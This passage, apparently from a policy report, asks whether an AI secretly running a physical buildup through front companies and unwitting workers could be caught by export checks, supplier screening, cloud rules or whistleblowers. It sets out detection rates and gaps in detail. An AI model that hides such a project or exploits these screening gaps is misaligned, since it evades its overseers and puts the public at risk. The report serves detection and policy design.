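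Adding a name to the watch list should take days. Specialists added names promptly for only 26 of the 94 unverified checks, and one entry took 706 days. They added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them. Until they were listed, these buyers could have applied for other goods without the extra scrutiny.

### Blue Lantern and the limits of a chosen sample

The State Department runs its own end-use checks on defence exports through the Blue Lantern programme. *End-use monitoring*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes every defence export the department licenses subject to these checks, but officials carry out only a few hundred a year. In fiscal 2025 they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They judged 27% of those closed unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before.

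The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that the foreign party refused to cooperate. In another 20, officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed. BIS would probably rate many of these cases unverified, so the closest comparison with State's 27% is the 19.5% of BIS's Russia-related checks that were unfavourable or unverified. Only 5.6% of those checks found signs of a violation, though BIS cites the 19.5% figure as proof that its checks work.

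Neither programme's results show how much of all trade is diverted. Officials choose shipments that look suspicious, so the results depend on how well they choose as well as on how common diversion is. Suppose officers visit 100 of 10,000 exports and find that 20 have been diverted. That finding is consistent with very different rates of diversion. If the officials choose extremely well, there may be only 25 diverted shipments in total, a rate of 0.25%, and the officers have caught 80% of them. If the officials choose no better than chance, about 2,000 have been diverted, a rate of 20%, and the officers have caught 1%.

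Blue Lantern's regional figures show how unstable such percentages can be. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40% to 10%. South and Central Asia accounted for only 4% of new checks in fiscal 2025, or about 16, so a few cases could explain most of the change there.

BIS could estimate how common diversion is by checking a random sample of shipments of controlled goods. If officers visited 300 and found no diversion, the true rate would very probably be below 1%, provided the inspections were reliable. This would take about a sixth of BIS's current checks. BIS would catch fewer offenders that year, but it would learn how well its targeting works. The sample would still be far too small to find one hidden project among millions of shipments.

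Evidence from outside the programmes suggests that diversion is common, at least where a government is determined to get the goods. The Senate report cites a finding by the KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv, that Russia's imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to pre-war levels by the end of 2023 despite the controls. Most of the trade ran through companies in third countries.

BIS has sometimes found such companies by looking for shared details instead of inspecting one shipment at a time. In 2024, it added to the Entity List 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey that housed hundreds of shell companies, which had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia. Each company's paperwork might have looked unremarkable, but hundreds of buyers at a few addresses are hard to explain. The same approach could uncover a buildup that bought through several related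 companies, but not one that bought through a single ordinary firm.

### What the AI-chip prosecutions reveal about timing

Smugglers of advanced AI chips also have to obtain restricted equipment, move it and hide where it is going. Several large prosecutions give some idea of how long such smuggling can continue.

The best-documented case involves Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and the case became public on 8 December. Investigators therefore discovered the scheme within about a year of its start. They may have discovered it much earlier, since the known shipments stopped after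 about seven months, but the shipments could have stopped for another reason.

It is less clear how investigators first learned of the scheme. The Justice Department credits cooperation between agencies, and CyberScoop reports that BIS investigators supplied affidavits. The payments left an obvious record, because Hsu's side received $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Since 2023, banks have been able to use a special term in suspicious-activity reports to flag suspected export evasion, but there is no indication that such a report started this investigation.

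Prosecutors charged two more businessmen in the same operation: Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs an IT services company in Virginia (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). The charging documents allege that each conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong-based logistics company. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

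In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, but its account omits when the shipments began and how investigators learned of them, so the case can't be used to estimate time to detection. If the accusations are true, the case shows a weakness in making exporters responsible for questioning buyers, because someone senior at the exporter was part of the scheme.

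These prosecutions provide one upper limit on time to detection, about a year, and do not confirm what triggered detection. They also involve repeated shipments of a product that investigators were watching closely, so a project that imported one controlled machine would attract less attention. Undiscovered schemes may also have lasted longer than Hsu's.

What counts as smuggling can also change quickly. The Wire China notes that on the day the Justice Department announced the case, the US government was moving to allow sales to China of the model that made up many of the smuggled chips. Officials who screen buyers against current rules may ignore a purchase that would have raised an alarm a few months earlier, or flag one that would not have.

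### Goods that never cross a border

The companies run by Hsu, Gong and Yuan were all in the United States. An American supplier would normally have needed no export licence to sell them chips for use in the country. Export controls would have applied only once someone planned to send the chips abroad.

The same limit matters more for a covert physical buildup. If the furniture company in the earlier example operates in Ohio and buys its woodworking machines, cable and shelving from American dealers, nobody applies for an export licence and no export control officer visits. Most of the goods needed to fit out a warehouse are not on any control list, so export officials would have little to examine even if some of them came from abroad.

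Export officials would have more to examine if the project were outside the United States and needed specialised American equipment. BIS's list of fiscal 2025 convictions includes a defendant sentenced to 33 months in prison in a case involving a jig grinder, a high-precision machine tool, destined for Russia. Secret nuclear programmes have also needed specialised parts from abroad, which gave officials something to look for.

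Whether export checks could detect the buildup therefore depends mainly on what the project needs. Buying an essential machine that is both controlled and foreign creates a chance of detection, though probably a small one. The chance is close to zero if every item is ordinary or available domestically, regardless of how many officers BIS hires. Some sensitive materials are restricted even in domestic sales, where the supplier usually has to decide whether the customer's story makes sense.

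## Customer screening by suppliers of sensitive goods

A few kinds of supplier have to check whether a customer should have the goods, even when the sale is domestic and the payment is in order. They sell things that could do serious harm and that fairly few people need, such as radioactive sources. They also know more about a purchase than a bank does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes this point about synthetic DNA, where an order reveals both what someone wants and who wants it.

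### What a supplier does with an order

The supplier verifies who the customer is, compares the item with a control list, and judges whether the intended use is plausible. It then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this process at companies that make DNA to order, including his own. Software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

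How closely a customer is checked therefore depends largely on whether the order includes a listed item. A well-known university may have to answer questions about a listed item, while an unknown customer who orders nothing on the list may face only a routine identity check.

Identity checks are also weak against human proxies. A laboratory technician who places an order for an employer has a real name and a real workplace, even if the instructions ultimately come from an AI. Like a bank's questions about a payment, questions about the order's purpose are a better test only if the technician has to answer in person.

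Four sectors show how much the rules differ.

| Sector | Does the law require screening? | Who must screen | Who receives reports | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | US: only as a condition of federal research money. EU: proposed | Suppliers that sell to federally funded buyers | The FBI and other federal authorities | 69 of more than 700 known suppliers screen visibly |
| Explosives precursors and hazardous chemicals | EU: yes, for listed precursors. US: no general federal duty | EU sellers and online marketplaces | A national contact point in each EU country | In principle, all legal EU sellers |
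| Radioactive sources | Yes, through licensing | The regulator, then the seller | The regulator and the police | In principle, all legal sellers |
| Large-scale computing | US: no general duty to verify customers by the end of 2025 | Providers decide for themselves | Usually nobody | Unknown |

### The new US policy on synthetic DNA

The US government first published guidance on DNA screening in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework required researchers who took federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screened. But guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that suppliers could choose their own screening tools. Suppliers also vouched for their own compliance.

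In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, anyone who receives federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes the policy in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

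To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check orders with a screener. A screener is software or a service that compares orders with the list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list, and test both screeners and suppliers. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve.

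The same rules apply to benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering each piece from a supplier. With narrow exceptions, a new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their staff buy.

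The policy doesn't cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. That figure is a poor guide to how many DNA orders the policy misses, since most DNA orders have nothing to do with pathogens. But a company set up for a covert physical buildup would be unlikely to apply for a federal research grant, so the policy probably wouldn't cover it. It would face screening only if its supplier chose to screen everyone.

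Experts who spoke to *Science* broadly welcomed the policy but listed other weaknesses, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only to newly sold benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it.

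Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in its next term. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

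Unusually, much of the industry wants such a law. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, and a customer turned away by a careful supplier may buy from a competitor that doesn't screen.

### Rules and market coverage outside the United States

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that national authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. They expect adoption in 2027. The proposal also includes a duty to report suspicious transactions. Unlike the US policy, the screening requirement would apply regardless of who pays for the research, so it would close the gap for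 private buyers in Europe.

The United Kingdom has published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers. A New Zealand bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms.

In most other countries, suppliers have no explicit duty to screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide map of more than 700 known suppliers, of which only 69 (just under 10%) have screening that an outsider can identify. The true share is probably higher, because some suppliers may screen without publicising it.

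A count of companies also gives a tiny supplier the same weight as a giant. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common screening protocol, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. Its members include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI. So most synthetic DNA may come from companies that have promised to screen, even though most companies have made no public promise. But for someone looking for a lax supplier, the number of companies matters more than their share of capacity.

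Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could have a large effect abroad because US buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep those customers. They estimate that domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate seems optimistic for the November 2026 policy, which covers only some American buyers and does not require suppliers to screen their other customers.

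Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the funder Sentinel Bio hopes to achieve by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets applied to the same group of suppliers and a buyer chose one at random, the chance of a flag would be

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

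That would be much higher than the figures for other checks in use today. But Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods change. Buyers with something to hide are also likely to seek out suppliers with weaker screening.

### Explosives precursors and other chemicals

Precursors are chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Many also have everyday uses, so a complete ban is impractical. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides customers into the general public and professionals. Members of the public may buy the most restricted products only if their country issues licences and they hold one.

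A professional buyer of a restricted product must prove their identity, describe their trade or business and state the intended use. The seller keeps this information for 18 months. The seller must report any sale or attempted sale that seems suspicious within 24 hours to a national contact point, usually part of the police or a ministry. Online marketplaces must also report, even if they never handle the goods.

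The regulation involves ordinary shop assistants in detection. A customer who can't say what a product is for, or who insists on paying in an unusual way, may give them grounds for a report. Because the rule covers all legal sellers, including small hardware shops as well as chemical distributors, it is unclear how many follow it.

The United States has no general equivalent. Its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, in force from 2007, covered about 3,200 sites that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inspected their security plans, which could include checks on customers to guard against theft and diversion. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, and Congress had not restored it by the end of 2025. Since the lapse, CISA has been able to advise sites but not enforce the standards.

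The lapse probably weakened the physical protection of chemical plants more than it weakened customer screening, because the programme never covered most retail sales. CISA and the FBI ask shops to report suspicious purchases of precursors, but participation is voluntary. Sellers of finished explosives, by contrast, must have a federal licence.

### Radioactive sources

Radioactive sources are small amounts of radioactive material, often sealed in metal, that hospitals use for treatment and industry uses for measuring and testing. In the United States, a buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that has taken over the commission's licensing role. The regulator asks what the source is for, who will handle it and how the buyer will protect it. The regulator therefore judges whether the buyer's plans are plausible before the buyer approaches a seller.

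The seller must then check that the customer's licence covers the source. For the most dangerous sources, it must confirm this through the regulator, and a national database tracks each source from owner to owner. Licence holders must report thefts and losses.

Sellers have less to decide under this system than DNA suppliers do, but a mistake by the licensing office can mislead every seller who relies on the licence.

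### Large-scale computing

A developer cannot monitor an AI that runs on private hardware, but the AI still needs powerful chips. If its principal rents them from a cloud provider, the provider has a record of the account holder, the payment method, and how many chips the customer used and when. The provider normally does not inspect the customer's work, and most customers would object if it did.

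In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would also require providers to tell the department when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about customers training powerful models, but the governor vetoed it.

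Cloud providers check customers to make sure they get paid and to comply with sanctions and export law. A card check can stop someone from using a stolen card, but it doesn't reveal why a customer who can pay wants the service. Even the 2024 proposal would have missed an American company acting for a hidden principal, because its identity checks covered only foreign customers.

Providers that rent out advanced chips would be well placed to screen customers if a law required it. Renting thousands of these chips is expensive and fairly rare, so a provider could question those customers individually. A smaller job would look like the work of thousands of ordinary businesses. Running a model that only has to send emails, place orders and manage a few workers takes far less computing than training a new one, so a rule aimed at training would probably not cover it.

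### What audits and test purchases found

Some organisations have tested suppliers and regulators by posing as customers, and the best-known tests concern DNA and radioactive material. In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the buyer adequately. Twenty years later, Edison, Toner and Esvelt published a much larger test, whose results Zakaria and colleagues summarise. GAO, the congressional auditor, tested the controls on radioactive sources three times.

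| Sponsor and year of publication | Attempts | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian journalist, 2006 | 1 DNA order | Delivered | Suppliers agreed a common protocol, and the government issued guidance in 2010 |
| GAO, 2007 | 2 applications for a radioactive materials licence | 1 granted, 1 withdrawn | The commission tightened its checks on new applicants, including site visits |
| GAO, 2016 | 3 applications for a radioactive materials licence | 1 granted, 2 unsuccessful | The commission reviewed its training and licensing guidance |
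| GAO, 2022 | 2 sellers of radioactive material | Both agreed to supply it | GAO recommended that sellers confirm more licences with the regulator |
| Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026 | 38 DNA suppliers | 36 shipped | The White House policy of November 2026 came later, though not necessarily in response |

The 2026 DNA test is the most informative because it covered 38 suppliers. Two of them, about 5%, did not ship the order. With so few refusals, the true refusal rate is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be above 18% for an order of this kind. The rate might be higher or lower for a different order.

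Membership in the industry consortium made no clear difference to whether suppliers shipped. Twelve of the 13 members in the test did, as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers. A supplier's promise to screen may therefore not be a reliable measure of safety.

Some of the suppliers that made the shipments may have followed the common protocol correctly, in which case the protocol was at fault. NIST plans to test both the screening tools and the suppliers that use them, which could help to distinguish a flawed protocol from careless suppliers.

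Monrad and colleagues want it to be hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Publishing each supplier's failures would reveal this. NIST could instead publish the overall detection rate and give each supplier its own result privately, which would still let outsiders judge whether the policy works.

For radioactive sources, the GAO tests suggest that visiting applicants helps screen them. In 2007 one of the two regulators intended to visit before granting a licence, and GAO withdrew that application. The two unsuccessful applications in 2016 failed after regulators visited the sites. These are far too few cases to estimate a detection rate, and the effectiveness of a visit also depends on what the officials ask.

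Each test measured whether a supplier or regulator stopped one request, not whether anyone would have recognised a larger project behind it. In the DNA test, one supplier could have refused the request without the other 37 knowing.

### Sharing refusals between suppliers

Suppose that every supplier in a market refuses nine out of ten dangerous orders, and that a refused buyer can simply try the next one. If the suppliers decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten agrees is

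1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the first supplier shared its refusal and all the others acted on it, the buyer would have only one real attempt, with a 10% chance of success. This improvement would not require any supplier to screen buyers more accurately.

Suppliers have reasons not to share information about orders they refuse. Customers expect confidentiality, especially when an order reveals unpublished research. Suppliers may also fear being sued for wrongly naming an honest customer, or breaching competition law by exchanging customer information with competitors. One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that share such information in good faith. Zakaria and colleagues recommend legally protected channels for suppliers to share anonymised data on rejected orders and attempts to get around screening.

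Anonymised data would show suppliers what kinds of dangerous orders were being placed, but not that the same person had already tried four competitors. To show that, the record would need a lasting code for each customer that suppliers could match without seeing the name. It would also need a way to correct mistakes, because otherwise, if one company wrongly refused a researcher, every other company could refuse them too.

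Under the new US policy, screeners will send flagged orders from many suppliers to the same federal authorities, which creates part of a shared record. An FBI analyst could then notice that several suppliers had flagged the same customer. The suppliers may get no feedback on their reports, a complaint banks make about theirs. In the EU, the contact points for explosives precursors can already compare reports from different shops in one country, including reports of attempted purchases.

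Information about suspicious customers is harder to share across borders. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China can inhibit such sharing. Suppliers in one country could then be unaware that a supplier in the other had refused a customer, even though large companies in both belong to the same consortium.

Records of refusals also leave out accepted orders. If the purpose of several purchases is clear only when they are seen together, each supplier may accept its order and have no refusal to share. To detect such purchases, suppliers or a trusted intermediary would have to compare accepted orders as well. That would expose far more about honest customers, and a company developing a new medicine would reasonably object.

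Keeping records of accepted orders is less intrusive, because nobody needs to look at them until there is a suspect. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) published an open letter of 3 June 2026 that calls for laws requiring both screening and recordkeeping. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the letter, and the records are meant to make orders traceable. Investigators who had a company's name could ask all suppliers about it at once, as they already can with banks. This would shorten investigations, but the records would not usually be the reason for opening one.

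Other parts of the biological supply chain also produce useful signals. Monrad and colleagues describe a new Sentinel Bio programme that will begin with automated laboratories and contract research organisations, which do laboratory work for paying clients. An AI without its own laboratory might need such a service. Sentinel Bio is also looking for better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police, so this part of the system is still being developed. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, so there are few people to build it.

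All these proposals are limited to biology. If a DNA supplier refused a customer, a chemical distributor or cloud provider with the same customer would not find out unless the police made the connection.

### Tools, electronics and building materials

Suppliers of most workshop goods do no comparable screening. If the furniture company from the earlier example orders a lathe, 40 metres of cable and a load of timber, the dealers check whether it can pay, and some compare its name with sanctions lists. They do not ask what the company will make, and they have no control list that would prompt them to ask. The same is largely true of electronics dealers, apart from the export rules on certain chips.

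The DNA model would not work well for these goods. A control list is useful when few people need the listed item and the supplier can learn to recognise a legitimate customer. Almost everyone who builds or repairs anything needs cable, so a list that included it would flag nearly every customer of a builder's merchant, and nearly every flag would be a false positive.

A dealer can still notice something strange, such as a furniture maker who orders industrial cooling equipment and no wood. The dealer is free to call the police but has no duty to report, no training in what to look for and no obvious office to call. An assistant in an EU hardware shop must report a suspicious purchase of a listed chemical within 24 hours, but can sell the same customer a generator without asking any questions.

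## Workers who notice and report

An electrician who connects a generator sees the room it is in, while the dealer who sold it only sees it leave the shop. But nobody is obliged to look closely, and noticing something odd leads to action only after several more steps.

### From an odd impression to a report

1. The worker has to notice something odd, such as wiring far too heavy for the machines in the room. Someone who comes for one afternoon has little to compare it with.
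2. The worker has to suspect harm. The Stockholm baristas noticed their café's odd orders but, knowing that an AI had placed them, treated them as a joke.
3. The worker has to know whom to tell. Anyone who finds a stolen car can call the police, but an electrician who feels uneasy about a workshop may have no crime to name.
4. The worker has to accept the risk of losing the job, being sued over a confidentiality clause, or drawing police attention to their own part in the work.
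5. Someone who can act has to believe the worker.

The fifth step can take years. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes how Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about unsound methods in the bureau's forensic laboratory. They ignored him, and the scandal became public in 1998. Whitehurst was an expert writing about his own field, and a temporary worker with doubts about a warehouse would have less standing.

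Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. Suppose a worker has a 30% chance of noticing something, a 30% chance of then suspecting harm, a 50% chance of knowing whom to tell, a 50% chance of accepting the risk and a 40% chance of being believed. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9%

With 20 such workers acting independently, the chance that at least one completes all five steps is about 17%. If twice as many noticed something, the chance would be about 30%. Workers also talk to each other, which could turn several vague doubts into a real suspicion or reassure everyone that nothing is wrong.

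### What fraud investigators learn from tips

Much of the evidence on how often workers report wrongdoing comes from research on employee fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that certified examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In each case, someone had used their job to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, for instance by stealing stock or billing for invented services.

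Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. They have ranked first in every edition since 1996. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds detected through tips also lasted a median of 12 months, compared with six for those detected by surveillance and seven for those detected by automated transaction monitoring. People evidently notice much that software and auditors miss, but they may need months to be sure and decide to report it.

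Fraud seems to end sooner when workers have a formal way to report it. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one. Some of the difference may have other causes, since an employer that sets up a hotline probably has better controls overall. Whistleblowers are using telephone hotlines less, and those who report through a formal channel now favour web forms (46%) and email (34%) over the telephone (23%).

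Examiners can only submit frauds that somebody found, so the 43% is not a detection rate. The typical duration would probably be longer if the study could include frauds that are still running.

### How far a hidden project resembles workplace fraud

Occupational fraud and covert buildup both usually rely on ordinary-looking paperwork. In ACFE's sample of fraud cases, only 11% involved no attempt at concealment, and in 39% the fraudster created false physical documents. A fraudster's colleague may see only one strange invoice or one missing pallet, much as an electrician working on a covert buildup may see only one strange room.

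The main difference is that in fraud the employer is the victim, so it wants to find out and pays for the auditors and the hotline. In a covert physical buildup, the employer is the wrongdoer or a front for the wrongdoer. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, in 32% of cases. If the supervisor is the AI, or someone who takes instructions from it, such a report would only warn whoever is running the project.

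A hidden project may also have no customers, who supplied about a fifth of the fraud tips.

Frauds by owners and executives are probably the closest match. They lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 14 for managers and eight for other employees. People at the top can override controls, and subordinates have more to lose by questioning a boss. But many executives answer to a board or an outside auditor, while a small front company might answer only to its hidden principal. Twenty-three months is therefore a better starting estimate than 12 for how long such a project might last, though it may still be too short.

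Surprisingly, frauds with one, two, and three or more perpetrators all lasted a median of 12 months, although a larger group has more people who could talk. The extra risk may be small for such small groups, or accomplices may offset it by covering for each other, as when one approves invoices that another has invented.

### Grimes's model of how secrets leak

Grimes tried to calculate how the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who share a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His model assumes that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak is enough. If N people know the secret throughout, the chance of exposure within t years is

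L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one reveals it. The exponential converts this yearly chance into a chance over t years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them after it had become the standard cure. The third was the FBI forensic scandal. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved the equation for p.

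| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For a secret shared by 10,000 people, the lowest rate gives a 96% chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year, so the yearly figure is 0.04. Over five years this becomes

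1 − e^(−5 × 0.04) ≈ 18%

The same calculation for both group sizes, with the lowest and highest leak rates, gives these chances of exposure within five years:

| People who know the secret | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

Grimes's paper implies that small conspiracies can last, though journalists mostly reported it as proof that large ones fail. At its lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure, and 125 people could do so for a century. Grimes thinks secrets last mainly because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet.

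### What critics found wrong with it

Within days of publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that some of the curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. The error affected groups whose numbers change, for instance because members die. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for those groups with one that adds up the risk over time. His results for groups of constant size did not change, so the two tables above still follow from his model.

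The formula has another flaw, which also affects groups of constant size. It treats the probability of a leak within a year as a rate. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the model needs at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, even if millions of people know the secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, worked in weeks instead and found that a secret shared by about 887,000 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The yearly version gives about three years for the same people at practically the same leak rate. For groups of up to 10,000 at the lowest leak rate, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

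Grimes's data are a bigger problem than his algebra. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the figure of 30,000 for the NSA includes the whole workforce, even janitors. Perhaps only hundreds of people, or even tens, knew about the programme. If 300 did, each was about 100 times as likely to leak as Grimes estimated. A secret shared by 100 people would then have an 18% chance of coming out within five years, instead of 0.2%.

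Hagen (2022), by contrast, argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's sample may overstate how likely people are to leak, because all three secrets in it came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes accepts this possibility but expects his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret to more than compensate. He may be right, but no one can check without knowing how many secrets have been kept.

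Hagen also doubts that a single leak is enough. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so for years anyone could read about it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, raised concerns with his managers and went to the press when they did not take him seriously. The study became a scandal only because he persisted and a newspaper was willing to run the story.

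The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, adds that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator: Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst each discovered what other people were doing. Hagen partly defends Grimes here, since all three worked for or within the institutions concerned and were better placed than most outsiders to find out. This is mildly encouraging for detecting a covert buildup, because it suggests that people who come across a secret at work can be more likely to expose it than those who agreed to keep it.

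### People who do not know there is a secret

In Grimes's model, N counts only the people who know the secret. Grimes notes that this excludes participants who are unaware of the deception, as unwitting proxies would be. He considers such unawareness unlikely in a climate science fraud, because other scientists would examine the data and notice. That reason applies less to painters and delivery drivers, who do not normally audit their employer.

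Suppose a project employs 100 people and only two of them know its purpose. N is then 2, and the chance of exposure within five years is 0.004% at the lowest leak rate and about 0.2% at the highest. If no human knows the purpose, N is zero and so is the calculated chance of exposure, however many workers the project hires.

Zero is too low, because a painter can find something out. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by people who are not in on the secret, although he notes that it would add to the risk. The fraud tips show that such discoveries can be important. Many of the employees and customers who gave them presumably had no part in the fraud but noticed something that did not make sense.

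An estimate for unwitting workers would therefore need to start instead from how often they learn enough to become suspicious. That probably depends on how long they stay, how much of the site they see and whether anyone has told them a cover story they could check.

Once unwitting workers find out, they may be much more likely to talk than Grimes's rates suggest. Two of his three cases come from security and law enforcement agencies, where, as Robbins notes, secrecy is part of the job and breaking it can have serious consequences. A painter who discovers that the furniture company is a front has taken no oath and may feel no loyalty to it. The difficulty is mostly that unwitting workers may not get through the first two steps, noticing and suspecting, which Grimes's model does not cover.

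### Whether people question a machine's instructions

A worker who knows that an AI is in charge might watch it more closely, or might excuse its strangest requests as glitches. Laboratory experiments with robots offer some evidence for both reactions.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a household robot made unusual requests of 40 visitors, such as pouring orange juice into a pot plant. Visitors who had seen the robot malfunction trusted it less but were about as likely to do what it asked. Their compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether they could undo the result.

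*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a mock emergency in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had just watched it navigate badly. The participants were under time pressure and may have assumed that the building's owners had tested the robot.

People obey machines less readily than they obey other people. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked volunteers to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. When a person gave the instructions, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% when a small humanoid robot gave them. Many of those who obeyed the robot complained or argued first.

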